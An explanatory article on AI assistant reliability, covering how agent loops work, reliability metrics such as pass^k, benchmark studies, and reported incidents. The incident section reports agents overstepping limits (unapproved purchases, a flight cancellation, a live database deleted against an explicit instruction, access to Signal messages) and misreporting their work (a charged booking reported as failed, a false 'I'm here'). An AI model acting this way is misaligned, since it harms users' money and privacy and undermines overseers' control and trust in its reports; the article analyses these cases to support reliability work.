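# Reliability of AI assistants: why they fail unpredictably and how developers try to make them dependable

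## What is an AI assistant, and what would make it reliable?

An AI assistant is software that answers a person's requests in ordinary language and carries out tasks for them. Early chat products mostly produced text, such as an answer or a draft letter. Current ones can also search a mailbox, fill in a web form, telephone a business or buy things. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Google began rolling out a free update of this kind to its Gemini assistant in November 2026, for hundreds of millions of people in six countries. In Google's example, an executive asked Gemini for an early Friday service appointment for the family car. Gemini found the two nearest dealerships, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a time and put it in the calendar in under five minutes.

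People like to hand over these errands because they are easy to describe and tedious to do. But assistants sometimes fail at errands that look just as easy, and neither users nor developers can predict which ones. Tracing how an assistant pays an electricity bill of $84.20 helps show how this can happen.

### Paying a bill, one step at a time

An AI assistant consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) stresses in its definition that the model never acts on its own. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies the model's instructions, runs its actions and returns the results.

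When a user types "Pay my electricity bill," the scaffold surrounds that sentence with a lot of other text before the model receives it. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), one scaffold adds a description of the assistant's role, notes saved from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the computing environment, rules of conduct, and instructions for particular kinds of work. The scaffold also supplies a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. Here, the list might include tools for searching email and making payments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that these tool definitions also reach the model as text, in the same message as the standing instructions.

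The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here it might name the email search and supply the words "electricity bill". The request has no effect outside the model until the scaffold reads it and runs the search. The scaffold then adds the result to the record, in this case a message from the utility about a bill for $84.20, due on the 15th.

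Next the scaffold calls the model again and sends it the whole record so far, because the model keeps nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026) describes each call as sampling a fresh answer from whatever the surrounding software has put back into the prompt. With the bill now in the record, the model produces a second tool call, which names the payment tool, the utility and the amount. The scaffold passes this to the bank, which transfers the money. The scaffold then adds the bank's reply, perhaps the word "accepted" and a reference number, to the record as another line of text. On the third call, the model produces an ordinary sentence reporting the payment, with no tool call. The scaffold treats that as the end of the job and shows the sentence to the user.

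An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The loop is simple enough that *Coding or Cheating?* writes it out in ten lines. It stops when the model responds without calling a tool, whether or not the bill has been paid. Nothing in the basic loop checks that response against the bank's records. Anthropic's *How tool use works* notes that the loop can also stop for other reasons, such as the output reaching its length limit, and the developer's software then has to deal with an unfinished task.

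Similarly, a tool call can be correctly formatted and still contain the wrong values. OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes every tool call match the format the developer specified, so a payment request will have an amount in the amount field. The model still chooses the amount, however, and could enter 842.00 instead of 84.20.

Many developers call the software layer a "harness". Some reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool list assembled beforehand, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the software keeps rebuilding these while it runs. The two therefore overlap in practice, and "scaffold" can refer to the whole layer. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, the scaffold controls what the model sees, what it can do, what carries over from step to step, and how errors are detected.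 Reliability also depends on the model, although *Phronix* attributes capability to the model and reliability to the loop around it. A scaffold can refuse a payment of $842.00 only if someone has set a rule that the payment breaks, and it would be better for the model to get the figure right in the first place.

### Ordinary software and the old voice assistants

The utility's own automatic payment service does the same job differently. Its programmers wrote a specification that it should charge the balance to the stored card on the due date, turned that into code, and tested the code against the specification. Given the same balance and card, the service should do the same thing every month. If it charges a customer twice, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code.

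Nobody can write a complete specification for an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language. "Pay my electricity bill" leaves out most of what the user means: pay this month's bill, not the one in last month's reminder, and pay it once, from the current account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules in ordinary language are expressive but ambiguous, while formal rules are precise but hard to write for open-ended tasks. Testing is also harder, because the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. A tester therefore needs a criterion such as success on at least 95% of runs, and has to vary the wording, tools and environment systematically. Programmers often judge a set of tests by how much of the code it runs, but that measure does not apply to an agent.

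Older voice assistants accepted speech but still relied on a specification. A developer who wrote a "skill" for Amazon's Alexa listed up to 250 intents, the actions the skill could perform, each with sample phrases and slots for the details. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* gives the example of a trip planner, in which the words "from Seattle to Portland on Friday" fill slots for two cities and a date. A dental practice could have built a booking intent in the same way, with slots for the day and time and a fixed rule that the caller must confirm before the booking goes ahead.

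In a 2023 press report quoted by MacStories, former engineers and employees of Apple, Amazon and Google described Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant as "command-and-control systems". These systems handled a finite set of requests and replied to any others that they could not help. However, Alexa could also match an unsupported request to the wrong intent and give an odd answer. In July 2018 Amazon added a special intent to catch such requests. Jeffress (2018) explained to developers in *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* that a skill could then steer the customer back to what it could do.

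### A wide front door and a narrow range

"Narrow" usually describes a system built for one task, such as playing chess. Today's assistants are not narrow in that sense, because they accept almost any request. When discussing reliability, it is more useful to call a system narrow if it is dependable only within a limited range of tasks, even if it accepts requests outside that range.

Older voice assistants could handle roughly the same range of requests they accepted, and they apologized when a request fell outside it. Current assistants also accept requests they can't handle reliably. An assistant might pay a bill correctly when the utility sends a plain statement, but make a mistake when the statement prints an old balance beside the new one. The user types the same request in both cases and may well get the same fluent report afterwards. Users have no list of the tasks an assistant handles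 reliably, and it can succeed at one errand but fail at another that seems equally simple to a person.

The range of tasks a system can do does not show how dependable it is. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its "envelope", the conditions it is meant to work in. The utility's payment service cannot book a dentist appointment, but its customers know exactly what to expect from it.

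### Four qualities of a reliable system

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Nearly every term in this definition needs clarifying when applied to an AI assistant. It is not obvious what counts as a failure. For example, an assistant that pays an $84.20 bill on time from the wrong account has settled the bill but may have overdrawn that account. The conditions are also open-ended, because the assistant may encounter any website, email or phrasing, and these change from month to month.

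Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer hold once anyone changes the model, the instructions or a tool. Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that has also measured how working agents behave, accept this standard as the goal but argue that measurement must begin before it is reached. They identify four qualities that aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries already have in common.

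The first is consistency, which means that the system behaves the same way each time under identical conditions. Regulators expect this of flight software and of the circuits that shut down a reactor. Given the same mailbox and the same request five times, an inconsistent assistant might pay the electricity bill three times and report twice that it cannot find a bill. The steps it takes and their cost can also vary. An agent that makes three tool calls on one run and 47 on the next is hard to budget for and audit, even if both runs succeed.

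Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change slightly. Car makers test for failed sensors and bad weather; an assistant mostly has to cope with variations in wording and format, and with faulty connections. Someone who asks for a dental appointment on "Friday morning" should get the same slot as someone who asks for "Friday AM". The booking should also still work if the dentist's page changes its date format from "2026-12-11" to "Dec 11, 2026". If the page fails to load, a robust assistant tries again or reports the problem, and does not conclude that the dentist has no free appointments.

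A system can also be predictable, meaning that people can foresee how it will fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures in advance, and many safety systems switch to a restricted mode when uncertainty grows too large. Suppose the dental practice has two branches and the user has not said which. A predictable assistant signals its doubt before it books, and it does so on the errands it would in fact get wrong. If an assistant sounds equally sure of everything, the user can't tell which errands are likely to go wrong.

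Finally, reliability requires bounded harm, meaning that the consequences stay tolerable when the system fails. Rabanser and colleagues call this "safety" in a deliberately limited sense. Aviation sets a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and tolerates minor faults far more often. If an assistant fails to pay a bill and the $84.20 stays in the account until a reminder arrives, the failure is a nuisance. Sending $8,420, or sending the right sum to a stranger, is more serious, although each of these errors would add one to a simple count of failures.

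These qualities concern ordinary variation and accidental faults. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks aside, while Pan and colleagues include them in the conditions that a reliability claim has to cover. Pan and colleagues also add two qualities for systems that act or keep records. Recoverability means that someone can detect, stop or reverse a wrong payment, for example, and governability means that someone can later establish why it happened and constrain what the system does next. Not every product needs all of these qualities in full. A brainstorming tool would not be much use if it consistently gave the same ideas, but nobody wants variety from a tool that pays bills.

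### Why average accuracy is not enough

Developers have mostly judged agents by accuracy, the share of tasks that succeed, but equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail. If two assistants each pay 90 bills out of 100 every month, both are 90% accurate. One might fail on the same ten each month, all from utilities whose websites require a code sent by text message. Its users soon learn to pay those by hand and can forget about the rest. The other might fail on a different ten each month, so its users must check all 100 payments and might as well pay the bills themselves.

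Greater accuracy does not by itself make an imperfect assistant consistent or its failures predictable, according to Rabanser and colleagues, though they accept that an assistant that never failed would have neither problem. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy needed for unattended, high-stakes work at somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. That threshold is a judgement, and it depends on volume. At 99% accuracy, a household that delegates only its monthly electricity bill would expect one failure in about eight years. A company that makes a million such payments a month would expect 10,000 failures every month, and if they followed no pattern, it would not know where to look for them.

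### Trust, and the step that nobody reads first

In October 2026, CBS News wrote in its summary of *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that "the more access you give personal AI agents, the more capable they can be", and then asked whether people should trust them. Trust, meaning that people rely on a system, is easy to confuse with trustworthiness, meaning that their reliance is justified. A user who has watched an assistant pay eleven monthly bills correctly will probably stop checking. Whether that trust is justified depends on whether the assistant still pays correctly in the twelfth month, when the utility redesigns its statement.

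People can trust an assistant more or less than it deserves. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that fluent writing and a human-like manner may lead people to trust agents too much, and that widely reported failures may lead them to trust agents too little. Researchers commonly count privacy, fairness and accountability as parts of trustworthiness, along with reliability. An assistant that paid every bill correctly but passed the user's bank statements to advertisers would be reliable but not trustworthy.

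How reliable an assistant needs to be depends on what happens to its output. When an assistant drafts an email asking the dentist for a new date, the user can read it, notice that it says Tuesday instead of Thursday, and correct it. Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review with the wide adoption of AI coding tools despite their imperfect reliability. When the assistant acts unattended, nobody checks its output before it takes effect. The researchers judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful helper but unacceptable on its own. Even human review catches only the errors that are visible in the draft, and only if someone reads it.

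A single errand can involve both assisting and acting. When an assistant pays an electricity bill, searching the mailbox for the bill and preparing the payment change nothing, and a bad search wastes a few seconds. Submitting the payment takes effect at once, so safeguards for bill payments concentrate on that one tool call.

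## What goes wrong when assistants act for people?

Most documented failures involve a step that, like the payment, takes effect before anyone reads it. Afterwards the user sees only an outcome, such as a bank statement showing a payment of $842.00 for a bill of $84.20. The model may have written the wrong amount in its tool call, the scaffold may have supplied another customer's bill, or both may have worked as designed under a permission broader than the user realized. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the bank statement looks the same in every case, and usually only the company has the logs that would show what happened. It is therefore easier to sort incidents by what visibly went wrong, and then ask what is known about the cause. None of the incidents described here appears to have involved an attacker, although hostile instructions in a web page or email can do similar damage.

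### Doing more than the user asked

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen eggs through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees and tip, without asking Fowler to approve the purchase. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying anything, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The company retired Operator later that year and moved its abilities into ChatGPT. In 2026, users of other assistants were reporting the same kind of failure.

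Several of these reports concern Instinct, an invite-only assistant that people text on iMessage or WhatsApp and connect to their credit card, email and other accounts. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes a post on X by a user who asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight. Instinct cancelled the flight, reportedly before showing what that would cost.

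The cause is not publicly known. The model may have misread the request, or the airline's website may have shown the terms only partway through the cancellation process, so that an agent looking for them had to begin cancelling and stop in time. A person would probably hesitate over a button marked "Confirm", but for an agent, pressing it is one more tool call, in the same format as the ones that only look things up.

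Unrequested actions vary widely in how much harm they do. A man in Los Angeles complained on X that Instinct had booked a restaurant table without his authorization, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee. Direct Message News, citing Business Insider, reports that the booking service Resy temporarily suspended another user's account after Instinct bombarded it with reservation attempts. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of a venture capital firm, who described the unapproved email as "innocuous". These stories rely on what customers and testers said about their own accounts. They are consistent with one another, but they describe only the result of each errand, not the steps that led to it.

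### Reporting that a payment failed when it went through

An assistant can also do roughly what the user wanted and then misreport it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* is a reporter's account of testing Muse, a consumer agent Meta launched in September 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written French summary of that account, the reporter gave Muse card details and asked it to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California. Muse displayed an error message indicating that the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged.

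The payment had gone through. When the reporter showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a Marriott confirmation number. But Muse had booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one reservation so that the reporter would not be charged another $408 plus taxes and fees.

A false report of failure is especially troublesome because the sensible response to a failed payment is to try again. If an assistant wrongly reports that the electricity payment failed, the user or the assistant may well pay another $84.20. A false report of success causes harm later, when the user arrives for a dental appointment and learns that the practice never received the booking.

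It is unclear which part of the system failed at the hotel. The payment service may have charged the card and then returned an error, in which case the model passed on the service's false information. The connection may have dropped before the confirmation arrived. Or the model may have received an ambiguous reply and added its own reassurance about the card. Ordinary software has long had ways to stop a retry from charging someone twice, and they work whichever explanation is right.

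### Inventing facts that people then act on

Hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, predates current assistants. Kiplinger's *Yes, Air Canada Must Pay A Partial Refund For Its Chatbot Error* describes how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could claim the reduced fare retroactively. When he applied, an employee told him that Air Canada did not allow retroactive claims. A Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to refund part of the price.

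That chatbot could only answer questions, and Moffatt made the purchase himself. An assistant that can also act can send false statements to people who never asked for them. Futurism's *Panic Stations*, which draws on company communications and an incident report, describes a case at Meta. A software engineer used an in-house agent to work through a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the answer, which contained inaccurate information, and for almost two hours engineers could open sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see.

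The agent gave a wrong answer and posted it without approval, and either failure alone might have done little harm. If only the engineer had seen the answer, he or she might have caught the mistake, and posting a correct answer without approval would have been a minor annoyance. The bad advice became a security problem only when a person acted on it, presumably because an answer on an official forum looked as if somebody had checked it.

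### Breaking an explicit prohibition

Operator and Instinct went beyond requests that were not fully spelled out, but in July 2025 an agent did what its user had expressly forbidden. Replit, a software company, sells an agent that builds and runs applications from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, an investor who was posting about his trial of it, had told it not to make any more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted his application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also wrongly told him that the deletion could not be undone, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate live databases from development ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

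The model was at fault because it produced a destructive command that contradicted its instructions, but the surrounding software let the command run. Lemkin's prohibition was part of the text sent to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Masad's remedies mostly changed the software so that a similar command would not reach live data.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. Press coverage repeated the word, but the explanation, though plausible, is weak evidence of the cause. The model generated it afterwards, using only the record that Lemkin could also read. To find the cause, an engineer would want the log of commands.

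### Permissions that reach further than users expect

The same caution applies to Muse's statement in September 2026 that "I never asked for consent." Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's report of the case. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and activated Muse. When a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, Muse agreed a price with him and gave him Robb's address. Usman thought he was writing to Robb. Several hours later he arrived at the building with his wife and daughter and messaged to say so. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing of the sale, and Usman gave up after 20 minutes.

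Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but he told the Guardian that he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he attributes the pickup arrangement to a standing setting for Marketplace messages and had expected Muse to ask for approval again before anyone visited. David Singleton of Meta replied on X that the company was looking into the case, and that in similar reports it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, concluded that Robb's screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used one it already had.

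Muse may have given out the address because its permissions were too broad. But the message that Robb was at home was false, whatever he had agreed to. One errand can therefore involve both a permission error and a model error, and tightening the settings would correct only the permission error.

A permission can also cause trouble when everything the model writes is true. Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees for the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had never connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read Android notifications, which can display the text of incoming messages.

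Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through the notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility settings for people with disabilities. Both routes bypassed Meta's "Connector" tool for linking Muse to other apps. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

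Meta says Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. According to *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), a company spokesperson added that Android users must opt in to notification access and that Mac users must confirm their choice a second time. The opt-in claim is hard to reconcile with the account of the employee who found the Android permission switched on by default. Even a user who did opt in might not have understood that "notifications" included private messages from an encrypted app.

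An assistant can also keep using a person's data after they withdraw permission. The AI Downside reports that Instinct was still bringing up material from a tester's inbox hours after the tester had revoked its access, and at first refused to delete stored Gmail messages. If the scaffold had kept its own copies, revoking access would have blocked new messages but left the old ones in place.

### Leaked messages or invented ones?

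Some of the messages that alarmed Meta's employees had no visible connection to their recipients, such as those about a childcare request the recipient had not made or products the recipient had not ordered. One man used Muse for fishing weather and tide times. In early November it added, unprompted, that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that he was seeing someone else's balances. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) mentions another employee, whom Muse offered to help message a seller about a coffee table. The employee called the exchange "not my conversation".

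The employees suspected that Muse was mixing up accounts. If they were right, the bank balances were real and the fault was in the scaffold, the software surrounding the model. The scaffold would have put one customer's text into the record it sent to the model for another, and the model would have given a sensible answer to the wrong person. Meta says it guards against this by running each agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the others.

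A member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave colleagues a different explanation. He said built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and the model appeared to hallucinate messages in response. If so, the balances did not belong to any real person. He added that these hallucinations unfortunately tended to involve uncomfortable topics such as finances and security.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations and that the company had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether the information was real or made up. Three days later, Ma wrote in Fortune that the hallucinations were confirmed, but his explanation came from Meta's own staff. That explanation is plausible, though part of the fault would still lie with the software. People wrote the prompts that made Muse start conversations without a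 request from the user, and Meta can change those prompts without retraining the model.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

A single well-documented case can prove that an assistant can buy something without approval or report a completed payment as failed. Incident reports can't be used to calculate how often such failures happen, because they leave out the total number of attempts, including the successful ones.

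The Muse posts can't be used to work out how often the app fails. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts, and people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times, which gives roughly one incident per 400,000 downloads. That figure means almost nothing because the posts came from Meta employees, not the public, and someone who downloads the app may give it no tasks or hundreds. Meta says employees also have access to different versions of Muse, so some of the faults may never have reached the public.

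Suppose the employees reported 25 failures. The failure rate would be 1% if they had given Muse 2,500 tasks, and 0.01% if they had given it 250,000. If they posted about only one failure in ten, both rates would be ten times higher.

Many failures probably go unreported. People write about errors that are expensive, frightening or funny, and only if they notice them. If an assistant books a dental appointment for the 20th when the practice had a free slot on the 12th, the user will probably never find out. The people who report failures are also unusual customers. Robb reviews technology, Lemkin and Stanton are investors, and Fowler and the hotel guest are journalists. They try products early, often to find out what goes wrong, and they have an audience for what they find.

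Constantin's and Ma's articles both retell the Reuters investigation. So does a post on the social network Mastodon by Waldvogel (2026), which quotes the investigation's account of a non-refundable Airbnb stay that Muse booked without an employee's permission. These four sources are one piece of evidence, though a reader who came across them all might mistake them for independent confirmation or for reports of several incidents.

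The missing number also weakens the companies' reassurances. Roberts made a claim about frequency when he called the Reuters examples "isolated incidents", and nobody can check it unless Meta publishes how many tasks Muse attempts and how many go wrong.

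## How often do assistants fail when the same task is repeated?

Incident reports don't show how often agents fail, but researchers can measure this by running the attempts themselves. In this kind of test, called a benchmark, they build a simulated business, such as a shop or an airline, and give an agent a fixed set of tasks to carry out in it. After each attempt, they restore the records to their starting state so that the agent can try the same task again under the same conditions. The tasks are artificial, but the researchers know exactly how many attempts there were and how many failed.

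### Three ways to count success

The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed. If an assistant pays the electricity bill correctly in 90 of 100 attempts, its pass@1 is 90%. For repeated attempts at the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed.

Pass@k suits work that somebody can check before using it. A programmer can ask for eight versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. Payments don't allow this, because if an assistant sends $84.20 to the wrong company, a later correct payment does not bring the money back. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where every attempt needs to succeed.

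To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. The obvious estimate is (c/n)^k, but on average it comes out too high when n is small. Yao and colleagues instead take every possible group of k runs and work out what share of the groups contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k). Suppose an assistant books a dental appointment correctly in three of five runs, a success rate of 60%. The five runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of the pairs, so pass^2 is 0.3. Both runs fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 0.9. The same five runs give a score of 30%, 60% or 90%, depending on the measure. A benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

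### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 90% but differ in consistency. An erratic agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on every attempt at every task. A steady agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Over eight attempts, the erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43, while the steady agent's is 0.90. The erratic agent has the higher pass@8, because it almost never fails eight times in a row.

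The steady agent is easier to use safely, like the assistant that fails on the same ten bills every month. Testing each errand once reveals all of the steady agent's failures, so a developer can block those errands. If the developer did the same for the erratic agent, it would still fail one time in ten on the remaining errands. The erratic agent has a 31% chance of paying eleven monthly bills in a row correctly, and it would still have a 10% chance of getting the twelfth wrong.

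A consistent agent has this advantage only if the tasks stay the same and someone can recognize the ones it fails. The harm caused by each failure also matters. A consistent agent that sends money to strangers when it fails is worse than an erratic one that occasionally gives up.

### Simulated customers

τ-bench, named after the Greek letter tau, was the benchmark for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k. It imitates the customer service desks of an online shop and an airline. The agent receives a written company policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. A separate model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

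In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if only one of these is possible, will accept whichever saves the most money. Under the instructions, the only correct outcome is to return the bottle. The agent can word its replies however it likes and look things up in any order. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final version and checks that the agent told the customer two specific sums of money.

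That check is easy to run and needs no human judgment, but it covers only the result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it returned the item without the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

In the 2024 test, GPT-4o, the best model, succeeded in 61% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25%. If it had had the same chance of success on every shop task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have been much more consistent on some tasks than on others.

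Current models do much better. In *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87% on the English version's airline tasks and 81% on its shop tasks. The tasks have changed since 2024, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

Yano and colleagues also found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions did not say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could only guess which one was in the answer key. A worse fault was that the scoring software treated empty replies as technical glitches and left an attempt out of the score if the problem persisted. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93% on the airline tasks under this rule and 29% once its empty replies counted as failures.

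### Running each task 20 times

Three or four runs per task give only a rough idea of consistency. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 tasks from the Thinkingbox benchmark 20 times each. The tasks are set in five invented organizations: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The simulated customer often leaves out a necessary fact and supplies it only if the agent asks. The agent passes if it makes every required change to the records and no others.

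| Model | Average success (pass@1) | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 closely resemble the steady and erratic agents in the example. Their averages differ by about one percentage point, but Opus 5 solved nearly twice as many tasks without a failed attempt. GPT-5.4 solved more tasks at least once, so it would look better if only the best attempt counted. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% on every attempt.

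Many of the failures would have been hard for a customer to notice. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent changed the records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. The database comparison showed that 78% of the failed runs left a wrong value in the records, and 43% included a change that should not have been there.

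In 477 of the benchmark's 507 tasks, the content of the agent's final message does not affect the score. An agent that booked a hotel room correctly and then told the customer the booking had failed, as Muse reportedly did, would pass. The simulated customers are also unusually easy to serve, since they stay cooperative and never change their minds.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) removed the conversation and made the tasks longer. Its 323 tasks are set in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner, all made by the Chinese company Tencent. For example, the agent might have to add every unavailable song in the user's favorites to a playlist. It has to find all of those songs before it acts, and it fails if it misses one. The average task involves about 25 changes to the database.

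Kimi-K3 had the best average, 73.8%, and succeeded in all three runs (pass^3) on 58.8% of tasks. When the agents could also write short programs to call the tools, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best pass^3, 68.7%, up from 50.8% without such programs. Changing the scaffold can therefore make the same model much more consistent. The absolute scores are a weaker guide to everyday errands, because Zheng and colleagues removed the tasks that a weak model could solve easily.

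Programming agents vary in a similar way. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100.

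*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that over ten runs, agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the details they filled in, such as search terms, date formats and the wording of messages. An agent booking a dental appointment, for example, could call the right booking tool every time but occasionally give it the wrong date.

### What the Princeton study measured

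Repeating a task unchanged tests only consistency. Rabanser and colleagues also set out to measure robustness, predictability and bounded harm, the other qualities in their account of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

They used two benchmarks. One was the airline part of τ-bench, cut down to 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly.

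Each agent attempted every task five times, with randomness set to zero where the developer allowed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They reworded each request five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of ordinary users. They made tool calls fail with errors such as time-outs, and they renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules.

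The study scores the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. In five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy. The full consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, the actions the agent took, and the time and money it used. An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the researchers corrected it before final publication.

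Robustness is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9.

Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with the Brier score, which compares the agent's stated confidence, c, with the outcome, y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent that fails after claiming 90% confidence gets 0.19 for that task, and one that fails after claiming 30% gets 0.91. They also report two parts of predictability separately. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. They measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

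The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers kept harm out of it because an average could hide a rare disaster. They calculate the harm score by multiplying the probability of a broken rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1.

### What improved and what did not

Over the two years the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of tools in τ-bench's airline tasks leaves an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

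Outcomes remained only modestly consistent across repeated runs, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. Calibration clearly improved. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Those models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, but was no better at distinguishing the tasks they would fail from those they would complete.

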